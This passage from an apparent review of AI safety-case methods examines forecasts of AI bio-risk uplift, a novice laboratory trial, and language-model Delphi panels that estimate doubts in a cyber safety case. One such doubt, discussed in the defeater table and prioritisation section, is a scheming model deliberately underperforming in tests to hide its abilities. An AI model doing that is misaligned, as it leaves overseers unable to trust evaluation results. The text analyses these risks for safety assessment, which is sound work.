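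This miss says more about the panel's forecasts of AI progress than about its estimate of the risk that would follow. Suppose an expert had given the capability a 5% chance of arriving by early 2026, and put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it did and 0.24% if it did not. Her overall estimate would be

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% = 0.3%.

Once the capability arrives, her own answers imply an estimate of 1.5%. Her error about timing makes the 0.3% estimate out of date, but the 1.5% could still be right.

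The estimate could also be too high. An expert who expected the capability after 2030 might take its early arrival as a sign that AI was advancing quickly in every relevant way, including the practical skills an attacker needs. But if o3 passed because the test was easier for a language model than she had thought, those other advances may not have happened, and she may well have misjudged what passing the test means.

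Parry and colleagues' survey is weak evidence that the 1.5% was too high. They ran it after August 2025, when AI had already met the condition, yet the median estimate was 0.3%. The respondents may have been more sceptical than the earlier panel, counted on safeguards, or not known about o3's score. Still, a group that knew the score and fully accepted the earlier conditional estimate would have answered closer to 1.5%.

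### A condition that a trial can test

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tied his estimate to the result of an experiment instead of a written test. He estimated that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if two conditions were met. A randomised trial had to find that AI enabled an additional 10% of science graduates to synthesise viruses like influenza, and an expert panel had to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

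Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median rose from 0.1% (90% range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%). The ranges overlap heavily, so the reviewers were much less sure of the size of the risk than of its direction. Their agreement with Righetti supports his estimates less than independent forecasts would, because they were reviewing his analysis and probably anchored on his numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped run this survey.

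### The novice trial

Righetti was also a senior author of the largest trial of this kind so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site, a non-profit, ran it in Massachusetts from June to August 2025.

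The study randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with goals but no instructions. The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core workflow: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

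Four participants in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the group without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the group with models would have given it the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

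The trial is more informative about the absolute difference. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect that runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The 10-point rise in Righetti's condition is outside this interval, but his condition concerned graduates and influenza, so the trial does not test it directly. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the results give some confidence that there was no large effect.

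Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison does, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

There were other signs of modest help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Those 21 results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

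*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two ratios don't conflict, because accuracy on questions and success in a laboratory are different measures. But a panel that knew only the accuracy result could easily expect too much of models in the laboratory, as most of the trial's forecasters did.

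### Forecasts set beside the result

Parry and colleagues collected predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They approached them after the trial had begun but before anyone knew the results. The table shows median forecasts of how many participants would complete the core sequence, and the ratio between the two medians.

| Source | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
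|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' medians came closest to both success rates, virologists' were furthest away, and biosecurity experts' fell in between. The virologists erred mainly by expecting novices to do well even without AI. But the ratio between their medians, 1.3, is closer to the result than the superforecasters' 2.0, and close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. After years in a laboratory, virologists may forget how hard the basics are but still have a fair idea of how little a chatbot adds.

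The trial was too small to measure the uplift precisely, but it showed that the forecasts for the group with models were too high. If that group's true success rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 1 in 280. The overall forecast of 12% for the internet-only group fits better, since that rate would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

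These calculations test the medians but not the forecasters' calibration, because a forecaster whose best guess was 27% could have given a range wide enough to include 5%. Parry and colleagues did score the ranges, using twelve questions about the trial with known answers. The 15 best scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. But answers to questions about the same trial tend to be correlated. Someone who happened to be pessimistic about novices would do well on many of them, so the scores amount to far fewer than twelve independent tests. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between the groups could also be partly due to chance.

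Such questions could serve as seed questions in Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance. Weighting the experts this way would not have changed the risk estimate much. The 15 best scorers gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, against 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of their answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70, even though they agreed about what novices can do in a laboratory.

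### How the result changed the risk estimates

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The answers also became much less spread out. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial results and to the forecasters having seen one another's predictions. Because the forecasters saw both, we can't tell how much of the narrowing came from new evidence and how much from pressure to conform, which can also narrow a Delphi panel's answers. Showing half of the forecasters only the trial results and the other half only one another's predictions would have separated the two effects.

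The forecasters also said how they would respond to a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median outbreak risk would be 0.7%, up from 0.3%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus slightly more than double the risk. This makes sense if most of the risk comes from elsewhere, such as laboratory accidents, which the survey counted, or attackers who are already skilled. Suppose attacks by novices make up a third of the risk and grow in proportion to their success. A fivefold rise in success then multiplies the total by

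2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 2.3,

which gives 0.7%. The same split gives 1.2% if half of the novices succeed, a tenfold rise, and the forecasters' median for that case was 1.3%. They may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are at least consistent with a simple model. They are also close to the 1.25% that the 2025 panel gave for a world in which half of non-experts could synthesise influenza.

For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% would succeed with models, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, only five successes would fall in that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a repeat would produce five successes less than a fifth of the time. The narrow range shows that the forecasters agreed, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the outcome is. For a repeat in 2030, the median forecast was 11%.

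### Newer models and other attackers

A later analysis of the trial's records by SecureBio and RAND suggests that 7% may be too low. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes the analysis, which drew on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrated on the choice of suitable materials and a method, a part of the DNA assembly task that needs no manual skill.

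The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials as having requested the right ones. But many of the 56 had requested several options, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Since 12 participants completed the task, success at the practical work may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, instead of the 12 in 56, or 21%, that had made poor laboratory technique seem to be the main obstacle.

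If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who choose well may also be better with their hands. Still, wrong advice from the models explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice might not improve results as much across the whole core sequence, which also requires growing cells and producing the virus.

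Participants' skill at using models also matters. In the trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors warns that such trials may underestimate what people can do once they learn to use a model well or have tools built on top of it. He adds that nobody yet knows whether trials underestimate or overestimate real-world effects.

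Even a perfect trial of novices would check only part of a panel's risk estimate. It would measure how often people like the participants succeed at the chosen tasks with the models they are given, but not how many people would want to cause an epidemic, whether the police would stop them, or whether a pathogen would spread. The actual trial also supplied the materials and equipment and kept the tasks separate, so it did not show that a novice could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project. It included no experts, and models might remove different obstacles for expert attackers. According to METR's commentary, trials with experts are likely to be much harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

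In a safety case, the trial could support a leaf claim such as "the models available in mid-2025 do not raise the share of novices who complete these tasks by 10 percentage points". A developer with a newer model would need another argument to connect this evidence to its own system. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

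METR's commentary therefore proposes running trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, though most of the costs were fixed and later trials could be faster. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a large uplift, so it does not suit models that anyone can download.

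## A model panel's estimates of doubts in a cyber safety case

Biology forecasters could check their predictions against the result of the novice trial. Most doubts in a safety case are never tested this way, and few developers have a human panel ready to judge them. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried a cheaper method, using instances of a language model as a Delphi panel. They tested the panel on forecasting questions with known answers, then asked it how likely each of the eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold.

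### Fifty instances in forty roles

The panel consisted of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each instance received one of 40 personas, such as "Economist - Macroeconomics" or "Policy Analyst - Regulatory Policies". The researchers assigned the personas in turn, so ten personas went to two instances each. They chose the personas for forecasting in general and mention no separate panel of security specialists for the cyber questions.

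A human panel gets its variety from people who know different things. All 50 instances had the same training, so their answers could differ only through their personas and temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At temperature *T*, the model raises each candidate word's usual probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Barrett and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5, which would change a 90% chance for one word and 10% for its only rival to 81% and 19%. A temperature of 2 produced useless answers and a temperature of 0 produced answers that varied too little, while results changed little between 1 and 1.75. Raising the temperature makes the instances disagree more without giving any of them information the others lack.

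In each round, every instance reads the question and gives a probability. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers is below 10 percentage points, the panel stops. Otherwise, each instance sees a summary of the round, including the individual answers, and answers again, for up to five rounds. The procedure therefore aims for consensus, like the original Delphi method but unlike the IDEA protocol.

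The final figure is a weighted mean, with each instance weighted by the inverse of the standard deviation of its answers across the rounds. Suppose one instance answers 90%, 91%, 90%, 91% and 90%. Another starts at 90%, sees the other answers, and then gives 70%, 60%, 60% and 60%. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and 11.7 percentage points, so the first instance gets about 24 times the weight of the second.

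This rule gives more weight to instances that don't change their answers, even though the panel has several rounds so that its members can learn from each other. Barrett and colleagues defend the rule as a way to emphasise stable and credible answers. At a high temperature, some of the movement between rounds is noise, so there is a case for discounting it, but the rule also discounts revisions made for good reasons. Cooke's method also weights experts unequally, but by accuracy. The team had 100 questions with known answers, so it could have weighted the personas in the same way.

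The formula also fails when an instance gives the same answer every time, because the deviation is then zero and the weight is infinite. If the panel reaches consensus in the first round, this happens to all 50 instances, since each has answered only once. The paper does not explain how the program handles these cases. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every deviation, but an instance that never changed its answer would still outweigh nearly all the others.

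### The test on Metaculus questions

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, an online forecasting community. All had appeared after 1 December 2023 and had since been resolved. The team reported that the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the model should not have seen the answers. For comparison, the team used the mean forecast of Metaculus users when each question closed.

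The team reports that the panel was better calibrated than Metaculus and attributes this to the panel's less extreme probabilities. But moderate forecasts are better calibrated than more extreme ones only if the extreme ones are overconfident, and even then the moderate forecasts may have much poorer resolution.

The paper's text gives no Brier score or measure of resolution for the panel, so the test doesn't show whether the panel could tell the events that would happen from those that would not. Well-calibrated forecasters can differ in this ability. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* reports on a tournament for automated forecasters in which the best of the bots and a group of professional forecasters were both well calibrated. The professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to the events that occurred and lower ones to those that did not. Their median forecast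 beat all 32 bots that had answered most of the questions.

GPT-4o-mini was probably less accurate than the Metaculus crowd. Lu (2025) writes in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that only a year earlier, language models had struggled to come close to a human crowd's accuracy. In the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a contributor rechecked a different system that supposedly forecast better than people. On 324 new questions, its Brier score was 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd (lower is better).

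The same contributor disputes the October 2023 cutoff for the training data, because GPT-4o could name the Speaker the US House of Representatives elected at the end of that month. Barrett and colleagues left a gap of at least a month after that cutoff, which covers this example. If the training data extended past that gap, the model might have seen some of the answers, which would make the panel look better than it was.

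Barrett and colleagues point out other ways the comparison was unfair to their panel. Metaculus users tend to be interested in forecasting, and they could keep revising until a question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's data ended. The researchers suggest comparing the panel with human forecasts from that earlier date, which would be a fairer test of accuracy. But the crowd also had good reason to give extreme probabilities, since many questions are nearly settled by the time they close.

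The researchers limit their claim to the questions they selected and say the result gives them preliminary confidence in using the panel on defeaters. The panel differed most from Metaculus on political and organisational questions, whose outcomes depended on strategic decisions and fast-changing information. Whether executives would shut down a profitable product is a question of this kind.

### Disagreement and error

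Disagreement within the panel might also signal a mistake. In the validation, the instances' answers tended to vary more on questions the panel got wrong than on questions it got right. Barrett and colleagues compared the two groups using the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to rank above those in another, and found a *p*-value of 0.053. If disagreement and error were unrelated, a difference at least this large would appear in about 5% of such tests.

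The researchers call this a strong tendency, but a *p*-value does not measure strength, and this one is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. They suggest that when the model has few reliable patterns to draw on, its instances use different fragments of what it has learned. A simpler explanation may be that forecasts near 50% leave the most room for answers to vary and would also often be wrong, if a forecast counted as right when it was on the correct side of 50%. Disagreement might then add no information beyond the average forecast. Comparing questions with similar average forecasts would test this.

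For each forecast, the team calculated a 95% credible interval by treating the probability as if it rested on ten observations. If the calculation starts by assuming that all probabilities are equally likely, a forecast of 70% gets an interval from about 39% to 89%. These intervals don't measure the panel's reliability, because their width depends on the choice of ten and not on how often the panel was wrong.

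### The eight estimates

Barrett and colleagues ran the whole procedure ten times for each defeater in the template. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten results and describes each doubt as Goemans and colleagues originally explained it.

| Defeater | Doubt | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D8.2 | Attackers may train a model on better data than the evaluators have | 73% | 4 points |
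| D2.1 | Harm from novel attacks may come faster than monitoring can respond | 71% | 6 points |
| D3.1 | Attack methods may stay secret for reasons of national security | 69% | 5 points |
| D5.2 | Combined test scores may not capture the model's full abilities | 68% | 5 points |
| D2.2 | Developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down | 67% | 6 points |
| D5.1 | Evaluators may choose tasks on which the model does badly | 66% | 4 points |
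| D8.1 | Evaluators may not know how others have enhanced similar models | 62% | 7 points |
| D8.3 | A scheming model may hide its abilities even after further training | 19% | 5 points |

The high figures for most of these doubts are unsurprising, because Goemans and colleagues deliberately left the doubts unresolved in the template. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on a safety case to remove or reduce most of them.

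It is hard to say what the figures are probabilities of. Goemans and colleagues treat the incentive against shutting a model down as a fact, so the statement in D2.2 should get nearly 100%. The uncertain part is whether a developer would give in to the incentive, and the 67% might refer to that or to something else. Several other doubts are worded only as things that "may" happen, which is true if there is any chance of them. The template also doesn't describe an actual company or AI system, so there were no test results or emergency protocols to show the instances. Barrett and colleagues suggest including the evidence in the prompt when a panel judges a leaf claim.

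The seven high estimates are too close together to rank. Their means have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, while results for a single defeater typically vary by about 5 points from run to run. If the results follow a bell curve, a single run would put D2.2 above D2.1 about a third of the time, and would reverse the order of the highest and lowest of the seven about one time in eleven.

Averaging ten runs reduces the noise enough to show that the model rates D8.2 above D8.1. However, only 8 of the 21 pairs of defeaters differ by more than two standard errors, and none of those 8 are neighbours in the ranking. Separating two defeaters that are 1 point apart would take about 200 runs of each. That many runs would rank the model's answers precisely, but wouldn't show whether the ranking matches the real order of the defeaters.

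The variation between runs is also surprisingly large for a panel of 50. If the panels stopped because they had reached consensus, their members' final answers had a standard deviation below 10 points. The mean of 50 independent answers would then vary by less than 1.4 points between runs, but the actual variation is 4 to 7 points. A panel that varies this much is equivalent to at most about two to six independent members. The feedback may pull all 50 instances towards whatever the first round happened to produce, or the weights may let a few instances that don't change their answers determine the result.

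This much variation would be a serious problem if the panel had to judge leaf claims. With seven components, a developer who wants 95% confidence overall can allow each about 0.7 points of doubt, and the panel's results vary by 6 to 10 times that amount. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because answers near 100% have less room to vary than answers near 70%. But even if the variation scaled with √(*p*(1 − *p*)), as it does for a proportion, it would be about 0.9 points at 99.3% confidence, which is more than the doubt the panel was supposed to measure.

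### Deciding which doubt to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues want the estimates to help a developer decide the order in which to investigate doubts, and do not use them to judge whether a system is safe. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to deal with every doubt before deployment, so the order affects only how soon the developer finds any serious flaws and how much work it wastes.

Their procedure starts with doubts about the argument's logic. It then takes up the doubts that, if true, would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, because such changes can make earlier investigations worthless. It scores only the remaining doubts, based on probability, gain in confidence and effort.

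If doubts are independent and a team wants to find one that holds, checking them in order of probability divided by effort, highest first, minimises the expected effort. For example, the panel gave the doubt about detecting attacks in time (D2.1) 71% and the doubt about executives (D2.2) 67%. Barrett and colleagues' worked example has efforts of 0.6 for detection and 0.8 for executives. Starting with detection takes an expected effort of 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.8 = 0.83, since the team checks the second doubt only if the first doesn't hold. Starting with executives takes 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.6 = 1.00.

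But the panel's probabilities barely affect this order. Replacing the worked example's hypothetical probabilities with the panel's changes the score for detection from 1.38 to 1.32 and the score for executives from 0.85 to 0.88. Even if the panel had been certain that the doubt about executives would hold, that doubt would have scored 1.29, and detection would still have come first.

The same is true of the other high estimates. Going from the lowest of the seven probabilities to the highest raises a score by at most 18%. Lowering the estimated effort from 0.6 to 0.5 raises it by 20%, and the safety team estimates effort by its own judgement. In effect, the team's views on effort would set the order, and it could get much the same order by giving all seven doubts the same probability.

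The panel does separate the scheming doubt from the rest. Scheming here means that a model deliberately does badly in tests to hide what it can do. With a probability of 19%, this doubt would come near the end of the list unless investigating it took very few resources. That could be a mistake, because if a model hid its abilities, all the test results in the safety case would be in doubt. In the second step of the procedure, a developer can move such a doubt up the list whatever its probability.

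The first two steps are therefore the most useful part of the method, and neither needs a panel. The scoring step can still help if the team has good reasons to think some doubts are much more likely to hold than others. GPT-4o-mini made only one such distinction, between scheming and the other doubts. This distinction agrees with Goemans and colleagues, who thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of scheming, but both judgements date from 2024 or early 2025 and would need revisiting for newer models.

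### A repeatable answer and a correct one

Barrett and colleagues value the method largely because outsiders can reproduce it. They describe the low variation between runs as consistency, and see adjustable temperature as an advantage over human experts. Reproducibility matters in safety cases because a regulator cannot repeat the judgment behind an executive's figure of 67%, but could rerun a published program and see whether it gives about the same answer. The regulator could also change the evidence in the prompt to find out which parts affect the estimate.

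Repeating the program only measures the noise in its answers. The expected squared error of an average over *n* runs is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*,

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *b* is the bias, the gap between the true value and the average of infinitely many runs. For D2.2, *s* is 6 points, so ten runs reduce the noise to about 1.9 points. If the right answer for a particular company were 40%, the bias would be 27 points however many times anyone ran the panel. Setting the temperature to 0 would make the answers nearly identical and leave a bias of some size in place.

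All ten runs used the same model, personas and wording, so they can't reveal errors that come from any of these. Changing the model would be a tougher test. *Scalable Delphi*, a later study of cyber risk, found that the choice of model affected estimates more than the choice of persona.

A developer could also misuse repeatability by running the panel ten times and reporting only the most favourable result. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the lowest of ten runs will on average be about 9 points below their mean, which could turn 67% into about 58%. Trying different wordings could lower the estimate further. Reviewers would need to see every run and prompt, and to agree on the question before the first run.

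Barrett and colleagues write that more work is needed to find out whether language models forecast well on the questions that matter for cyber safety cases. They also suggest a mixed method, in which a model panel gives its estimates and reasons to human experts, who correct them using current data and their own knowledge. This method would be harder to reproduce exactly, but the experts could notice if a question was badly worded or an important fact was missing.

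### Newer models and later work

GPT-4o-mini is long out of date. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, places automated forecasters ahead of the general public and behind the best human forecasters. One ranking it covers sets GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family, as zero on its skill scale. A panel built on a current model would very probably forecast Metaculus questions better than the 2025 panel did. But there would still be no outcomes to check its estimates of the template's defeaters against, and better forecasting would not make a vague defeater more precise.

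No later study appears to have asked a model panel to estimate the probabilities of a safety case's claims or defeaters. The model panels in SaferAI's December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and in *Scalable Delphi* instead estimated quantities such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds. Other researchers have used language models differently in work on safety cases. For example, *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explores using them to review whole arguments automatically.

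*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) deals with an earlier stage, when a model writes the doubts. It cites a 2024 study in which two safety experts reviewed model-written defeaters and agreed little about their quality. To reduce subjective bias, the 2026 paper proposes a language-processing program that would score the defeaters instead. The program would score the same defeater the same way each time, but when experts disagree about what makes a defeater good, there is no accepted answer to check its scores against.

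## Model panels compared with human experts and known answers

Barrett, Fox and colleagues had no human estimates to compare with their GPT-4o-mini panel's estimates of the eight defeaters. Nine cybersecurity experts had already estimated how much AI would help the criminals in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, so SaferAI could compare their answers with a language model's answers to the same questions. Two researchers then repeated the comparison with other models, and also tested those models on quantities whose true values they knew.

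### SaferAI's simulated experts

Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five cybersecurity experts with different skills. Each instance received a persona, the baseline figures for a risk factor, and the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI model could solve. It then followed fixed steps: break the task into parts, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider what the estimate's range implied, and give final figures.

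The team used a single round because a second round did not significantly change the quality of the estimates in early experiments. This is unsurprising, since five instances of the same model have mostly the same information.

For the probabilities of the attack steps, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human experts on average and never differed by more than 15%. For counts and amounts of money, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If two of them are 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the human figure, which is a factor of 11 from those two gaps alone. In the complete risk model, the human experts' estimates sometimes gave an increase in yearly damage more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimates did. Six of the ten factors were probabilities, so a simulated panel can agree closely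 with human experts on most factors and still produce a very different estimate of the increase in damage.

Murray and colleagues cite a companion post by Quarks and others, *Technical report: LLM-simulated expert judgement for quantitative AI risk estimation* (2025), for earlier experiments in which the simulated experts showed the same caution, resembling the more conservative humans. They conclude that the simulated panel may systematically underestimate total risk.

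The simulated experts also estimated lower uplift for some harder tasks than for easier ones. The prompt stated that the AI could solve every task up to and including the one described, so the criminals' uplift should never have fallen as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model responded to how relevant each task was to the attack step, or that its judgment of difficulty was more accurate than their ranking. Krys, a co-author of the study, recalls that some human experts also found certain tasks not really relevant to the step they had to estimate. But the humans saw all five tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising figures. Showing each instance of the model all five tasks at once would test that explanation.

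### Eight scenarios without a human panel

SaferAI relied on the simulated experts for its other eight scenarios, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state hackers. One cybersecurity expert checked all the uplift estimates for implausible values.

The AI models available in autumn 2025 raised the calculated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. The risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. In their explanations, the simulated experts wrote that current AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers.

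That may be true, but part of the fall came from the way the panel expressed uncertainty. Many baseline ranges were lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower and more symmetrical ones. For example, the ransomware baseline of 10 criminal groups has a mean of about 13.5 under the PERT formula, because its range runs from 1 to 40. Suppose a simulated expert thinks that AI changes nothing, so she keeps the estimate of 10 but gives a range of 8 to 13. The mean is now

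(8 + 4 × 10 + 13)/6 = 10.2,

and the calculated risk falls by a quarter. Asking by what factor AI would change a quantity, then applying that factor to the whole baseline distribution, would avoid the problem.

Murray and colleagues think the results can still help to compare risks. This works if the simulated experts are wrong by about the same factor everywhere, but the one comparison with humans suggests they are not. Their estimates were much lower than the humans' for counts and losses, but not for probabilities of success. A scenario in which AI mainly adds attackers would then look less serious than one in which it mainly makes each attack more likely to succeed.

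The same bias could explain the study's finding that the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest source of added risk in any scenario. The simulated experts attributed this to the risk of police attention and a lack of infrastructure. Criminals may well face those limits, but a panel that is cautious about counts would probably have produced the same finding even if they did not.

### Held-out benchmark scores

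Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz tested model panels more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*, a February 2026 paper they have since revised. Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI report, and the pair adapted SaferAI's personas, so their work is not a fully independent check. Each panel has five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. After the first round, another instance of the model, acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values without naming anyone, and the panellists revise their answers. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the whole ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost $11.

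Nobody knows the true uplift from AI, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panel on related quantities that they could check. They took the published success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks: Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a set of 1,507 software vulnerabilities. They hid one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents.

In the revised version, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores, compared with 0.87 to 0.95 in the February version. A correlation near 1 shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true scores, but estimates that were all double the true scores would also have a correlation of 1. The size of the errors is therefore more informative, and it was small. On Cybench, the two panels missed by an average of 4.5 and 4.9 percentage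 points.

Lorenz and Fritz also give Brier scores and split them into parts, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues did not do for GPT-4o-mini. Across 73 hidden scores, the two models scored 0.129 and 0.128. For scores at that level, the calculation is

0.006 − 0.040 + 0.163 = 0.129,

where 0.006 is the calibration error, 0.040 is the resolution, and 0.163 depends only on how often the agents succeeded. The panels gained far more by telling strong agents from weak ones than they lost through poor calibration. These figures mostly describe CyberGym, which supplied 95% of the individual results. On that benchmark the calibration error was small but larger than chance would explain.

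The models could have seen some Cybench scores in training, but memory explains little of the panels' accuracy. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall each agent's score with no other information, the average errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. For agents whose results came out after a model's training data ended, the panels' errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly larger than for all agents.

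A further test withheld evidence from the panels. In the February version, the correlation between their estimates and the true Cybench scores was near or below zero when they saw only anonymous numbers, and above 0.85 when they also knew the benchmark and the agents. On BountyBench, the correlation rose only from about 0.82 to above 0.92. The anonymous BountyBench table is already informative because each agent has three scores, for detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities. Predicting each score from the average for that type of task gave a correlation of 0.79.

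The comparison for Cybench and CyberGym was much too easy. There, Lorenz and Fritz set the panels against the average of all the other agents' scores. If *n* agents have a total score of *S* and the hidden score is *x*, that average is

(*S* − *x*)/(*n* − 1).

This baseline's prediction goes down whenever *x* goes up, so its correlation with the true scores is always −1, and any sensible method will beat it. A harder baseline to beat would be to order the agents by release date and predict that each one scores about halfway between its neighbours.

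### The malware and ransomware studies repeated

Lorenz and Fritz then gave their panels the questions from three studies with human experts. The first was the malware pilot that Murray and colleagues published in March 2025, in which Group A expected AI to help criminals much more than Group B did. The two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points over the five exercises. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5.0 points. Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates, which differed from Group A's by 12.8 points.

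*Scalable Delphi* concludes that GPT-5.1 was closer to a human panel than the two human panels were to each other. But if GPT-5.1's estimates were 5.0 points from Group A's on average, they must have been at least 11.6 points from Group B's. The model's estimates were close to those of one group of three people, and nobody has established which group was right. Any estimates close to either group's would have met the same standard, including estimates close to those of whichever group was wrong.

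The models differed most from the humans on Unbreakable, the third exercise. They estimated a 51% to 61% chance of success, while the two human groups estimated 30% to 39%. Some of the human experts thought this exercise took people a long time but was not especially difficult. The models seem to have taken the time at face value.

In the ransomware study, both model panels stayed close to the human medians for probabilities, as SaferAI's simulated experts had. They differed on the number of criminal groups and how often each would attack. The table gives the final medians for an AI model that could solve the hardest task. The last row is the product of the two medians, which is only a rough estimate of the total number of attacks.

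| Estimate | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |
| Total attempts per year | 2,000 | 8,370 | 12,000 | 157,500 |

By this rough measure, attacks would become about 4 times as frequent according to GPT-5.1, 6 times according to the human experts and 79 times according to Opus 4.1.

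The written explanations do not help a reader choose between the models. A regulator could find every argument in a model's explanation reasonable and still have no grounds for accepting its number. Both panels named the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market, about equally often, but they differed on how far those limits would let the numbers rise. Lorenz and Fritz had another model label 1,862 human and machine explanations by the kinds of reasoning they contained. The panel and the question together explained 27% of the variation in uplift, and adding the kinds of reasoning raised that to only 29%.

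### An ambiguous question about ransoms

Both model panels at first estimated ransoms far below the baseline. Lorenz and Fritz traced the difference to the worksheet, which listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays. The question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. An expert could start from $550,000 if she counted an attack as successful only when the victim pays, or from 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000 if she also counted attacks in which the victim doesn't pay.

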